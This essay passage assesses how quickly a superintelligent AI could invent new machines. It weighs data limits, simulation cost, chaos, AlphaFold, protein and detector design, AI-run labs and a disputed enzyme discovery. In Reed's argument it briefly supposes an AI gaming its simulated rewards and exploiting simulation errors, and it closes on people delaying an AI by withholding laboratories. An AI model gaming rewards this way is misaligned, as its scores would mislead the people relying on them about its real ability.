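*Think Twice* replies that people have often failed to notice what they could already have done. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, none flew until 1783. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gives a more recent example. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. So existing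 knowledge contains inventions that nobody has noticed. These examples don't show how many there are, or whether a particular machine is one of them, because historians can only list the ones that somebody eventually found.

Amodei disagrees with people who expect a superintelligence to transform the world in days and with those who expect it to add very little. He imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five factors that would limit them. Cells, hardware and people can respond only so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious theorists have too few measurements to choose between their theories. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new ideas. Finally, the laws of physics make some things impossible.

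Some of these factors would matter less over time. An AI could design a bigger particle accelerator, or invent a test on cells in a dish that replaces an experiment on animals. Amodei therefore expects these factors to severely limit what AI can do at first, but he expects AI to gradually work around most of them. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers of AI, repeats the same definition of powerful AI.

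He thinks AI could speed up major discoveries in biology by a factor of ten or more. One of his reasons is that the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or the number of experiments. Another is that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. This second reason is better support for more discoveries overall than for any one discovery coming sooner. Ten times as many teams might make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project took as long as before. A forecast that an AI will build a particular machine within three years depends on that one project going faster.

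### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a much stronger claim about old data. In this short story, a civilisation of very clever people receives pictures from another universe, one every ten years, and works out much of that universe's physics from the first few. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

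The computational physicist titotal objects that the frames contain almost no evidence for general relativity. Even the attraction between apples that Newton's law predicts would be too small to see. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze would push them several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls and a cage to keep out the wind. Einstein's correction to the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface is less than one part in a billion.

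A bit of data helps to identify a physical law only if it would probably have been different under a rival theory. Three webcam frames can therefore fail to reveal general relativity even though they contain about 22 million bits, far more than it takes to write down Einstein's equations. titotal compares the problem to taking a picture with a 400-megapixel camera and leaving the lens cap on. He also says that the apple and grass pictures in his essay are computer graphics, made by software that includes no law of gravity between masses, so someone who deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

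Yudkowsky acknowledges in the story that data limit what anyone can learn. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. He thinks people underestimate how far this limit is above human performance. He claims only that the AI would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. A reasoner that listed every simple theory would include Einstein's before seeing any apple, but would have no reason to rely on it at that point.

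*Think Twice* gives an example that supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to store. They already knew what Napoleon looked like, and picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits. Someone who had never seen his face could not learn it from those 168 bits.

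titotal grants that no real AI would know as little as the one in this example. It would start with every physics textbook and would not need to rediscover gravity. For a new machine, it would more often lack facts about particular materials and surfaces, and the problem of the apples would return. Even a very large collection of data does not help if nobody has measured the relevant effect.

### Known laws that cost too much to use

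People know the equations that govern ordinary matter, so an AI might try to replace laboratory work with calculation. The obstacle is the size of the calculation. Because electrons in a material do not have separate positions in quantum mechanics, an exact description must give a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons together. If each electron can be at any of 1,000 points (a 10 by 10 by 10 grid), two electrons have a million arrangements and 28 electrons have 10^84, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons in total.

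Physicists therefore use approximations such as density functional theory, which Freitas and Merkle used for their diamond tool. The standard version works with the overall density of electrons, and its computing time grows roughly as the cube of their number. If a computer takes one minute for 100 electrons, it needs 17 hours for 1,000 and about two years for 10,000. GW is more accurate, but in its usual form its computing time grows as the fourth power. If it takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it needs 19,000 years for 10,000. In 2006 Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues used a careful version of GW to calculate band gaps, the energies that determine which colours of light a material absorbs. Their result for diamond was still about 8 percent off.

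An AI could probably find better approximations, as people continue to do, and a large quantum computer might handle some of these problems directly. Nobody knows how accurate an approximation can be if it uses little computation. The amount of computation needed for an exact answer does not settle this, because engineers rarely need an exact answer.

Engineers can measure a property once and use the result in many designs. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler points out that they look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table, or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculate it. They then calculate how to build a bridge. A commenter on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* quotes this passage as a reason for optimism, since engineers can succeed with incomplete knowledge, but someone still had to test the steel. The post makes the same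 point about electronics. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every component on it. No one has a comparable catalogue of parts for nanomachines.

### Chaos and weather forecasts

Even a perfect model with unlimited computing power may not give a useful prediction if the system is chaotic, meaning that small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the error doubles every d days, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size E, the forecast lasts for

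T = d × log₂(E/e)

If forecast errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only 20 days. More accurate measurement helps even less in the real atmosphere, because errors on the scale of a thunderstorm double within hours. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that day-to-day weather may be unpredictable beyond about two weeks, no matter how small the initial errors are.

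AI has greatly improved weather forecasting without clearly breaking this limit. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading European forecasting system on 97 percent of 1,320 measures of accuracy. GenCast learned from four decades of past weather and produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim reported skilful forecasts beyond 30 days from GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model. But they chose the starting conditions by looking at the weather that followed, which a real forecaster cannot do. A 2023 study found that a similar AI model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so GraphCast may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

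Chaos is a smaller problem for someone who can choose what to build. A bridge damps small vibrations instead of amplifying them, and most machines work because their designers avoided parts whose behaviour depends on tiny disturbances. An AI that had to predict next month's weather or a country's politics couldn't choose a more predictable system to work with.

### Proteins and gravitational waves

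Protein folding once looked clearly too large a problem to calculate. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, there would be 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. In a reply to *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, Yudkowsky recalls that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not solve the problem. He had expected that one could at least solve it for proteins chosen because they were easy to predict.

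In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratories measure them. It learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, rather than searching through the possible shapes or simulating the atoms as they folded. At a commonly estimated $100,000 each, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so these paired mutations suggest which parts of the chain lie close together.

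Yudkowsky is right that this refutes a common style of argument. The size of an exact calculation doesn't show that nobody can find the answer some other way. But AlphaFold relied on experiments that other people had already done. Commenters on the same post add that its predictions are still uncertain for some regions and less accurate for long loops, and that small errors would build up in a machine that had to work the first time.

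Protein design is closer to inventing a machine, because the designer wants a molecule that may never have existed. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo designed proteins to bind to eight chosen targets. When people tested the designs, between 9 and 88 percent worked on seven of the targets, and none worked on the eighth. At a 9 percent success rate, a batch of 25 designs has about a 90 percent chance of containing one that works. A laboratory can test all 25 together, which clearly fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to run many unreliable tests at once.

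Software has also designed better instruments than people had. A gravitational-wave detector sends laser beams along arms kilometres long and measures tiny changes in their length. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a physics journal in 2025), Mario Krenn and colleagues had a computer search possible arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other parts. In simulation, dozens of the designs it found beat the best human plans for future detectors. The best could observe up to 50 times as large a volume of space, or about 3.7 times as far in every direction. One design sends the light around an extra ring several kilometres long. The physicists took months to understand why this helps. They concluded that it probably reduces noise by a method that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

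Nobody has built any of these detectors, but there is good reason to trust the simulations. Physicists have tested the theory of lasers and mirrors very thoroughly, and applying it takes little computing power. A builder would mainly have to worry about what the simulations leave out, such as stray light or a slightly misshapen mirror.

### Laboratories run by AI

An AI that has to wait for experiments can at least run them itself. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, used robots and software to try to make 58 inorganic compounds, and reported making 41 of them in 17 days. Chemists who examined the results the next year concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns used to identify the products. The robots mixed and heated the ingredients quickly, but identifying the products still took human experts.

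OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a more convincing result in February 2026. They connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The model tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making one standard protein by 40 percent. People would rarely attempt 6,000 mixtures in a round. But the model was improving a process that already worked, with known ingredients and a simple measure of success, and people still had to handle the chemicals.

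In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that a Claude model had spotted a new enzyme system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for a known enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR. Anthropic said its researchers' only contributions were the initial instructions and the laboratory work.

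Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents these as early results and says the system's function is still unknown. Other scientists had not yet reviewed them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme itself, so the claim concerns the repeats and the extra protein. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the identification of the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

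Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by its own reasoning or with the help of his team's work. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* adds that Mestre had studied the system for four years but had not yet published his findings. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

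Outsiders cannot settle this from the two statements. If Anthropic is right, its agents found in a day what a human team had also found, which is good evidence that public databases contain undiscovered facts. If Mestre's suspicion is right, four years of human work deserve part of the credit. Either way, the DNA sequences came from laboratories, and 21 hours of searching did not reveal what the system does.

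### Practice without records

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that missing data will hold back AI in most fields, even after AIs can do all AI research. He thinks AIs become good at whatever they get to practise. Programmers' work is code, and enormous amounts of it are online. For most other jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Learning ten times as much from each example would not help an AI that had no examples.

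Reed argues that simulated practice doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that has not mastered a task can't tell whether its simulation rewards the right thing. Even in programming, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. An isolated AI might therefore keep raising its scores without becoming more capable. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will require AI companies to deploy their systems throughout the economy and learn from the results.

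Reed says that nobody can simulate a market, because customers' preferences don't exist in any database until they make their choices. This part of the argument has little to do with building machines, because electrons have no such preferences. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human without studying human games, because the rules determine who has won. An AI can practise engineering in the same way wherever a calculation that takes little computing power gives the right answer, as it did for the detectors. Where the calculation is unreliable, Reed's worry is justified, because the AI would learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

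Mathematics shows how fast AI can improve when it needs almost no physical experiments. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, equivalent to a silver medal, but took up to three days on some of them. A year later, another DeepMind model scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. In January 2026, AI systems solved a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a proof that a computer could check line by line. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement means what people intended, but the work requires no laboratory, so an AI can make thousands of attempts in a day and learn from each.

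Progress would be slower in a field where each attempt takes a week. An AI that needed 10,000 attempts and could run 100 at a time would take almost two years. If it could learn as much from 500, it would take five weeks.

### Feats with no known method

Anthropic's enzyme system already existed in nature, and GPT-5 improved a recipe that already worked, so neither is much evidence of an AI's ability to build something that nobody knows how to build. AlphaFold is more relevant because it found protein structures that nobody could calculate, although cells were already folding those proteins. The detectors and the designed proteins are the most relevant because in both cases software produced new designs. People then made the proteins and found that they often worked.

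These successes relied on parts whose behaviour people already understood, or on a large collection of measurements. An AI could design solar cells for the solar-powered factory much as Krenn's software designed detectors, and might design protein tools for the factory's early stages much as AlphaProteo designed its molecules. Rigid diamond machinery has neither advantage. There is no comparable collection of measurements from working diamond parts, and calculated bond energies only partly predicted the results of the experiments with carbon on silicon. Calculation may become more reliable as experimenters find out which simulations to trust.

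A few tests can greatly improve such a project's chances. Suppose the design depends on 1,000 separate predictions, each 99.9 percent certain. The chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent, and if the finished machine fails, its builder may not know why. If the builder instead divides the machine into ten equal sections and tests each one separately, each has a 90 percent chance of working the first time. About one section will need another attempt, and the builder will know which. If the builder tests the sections in parallel, and they work together as well as they do apart, the project will take two or three rounds of testing instead of one.

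But predictions about a new kind of machine are unlikely to be that reliable. If each has a 99 percent chance of being right, a section that depends on 100 of them has only a 37 percent chance of working, and the whole machine has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. An AI would then need many rounds of testing to improve its predictions before it could build anything complicated, and Binder's doubling times would apply only after that.

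How long each round of testing takes depends on the equipment the AI can use. If the factory needed 100 rounds, they would take about eight years at one a month, but little more than three months at one a day. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* predicts that an AI would need leading human laboratories for at least several years, and argues that people could deliberately delay it by refusing to cooperate. It also lists developments that would weaken this argument, including humanoid robots, factories that can make new products without major retooling, and further research on nanomachines.
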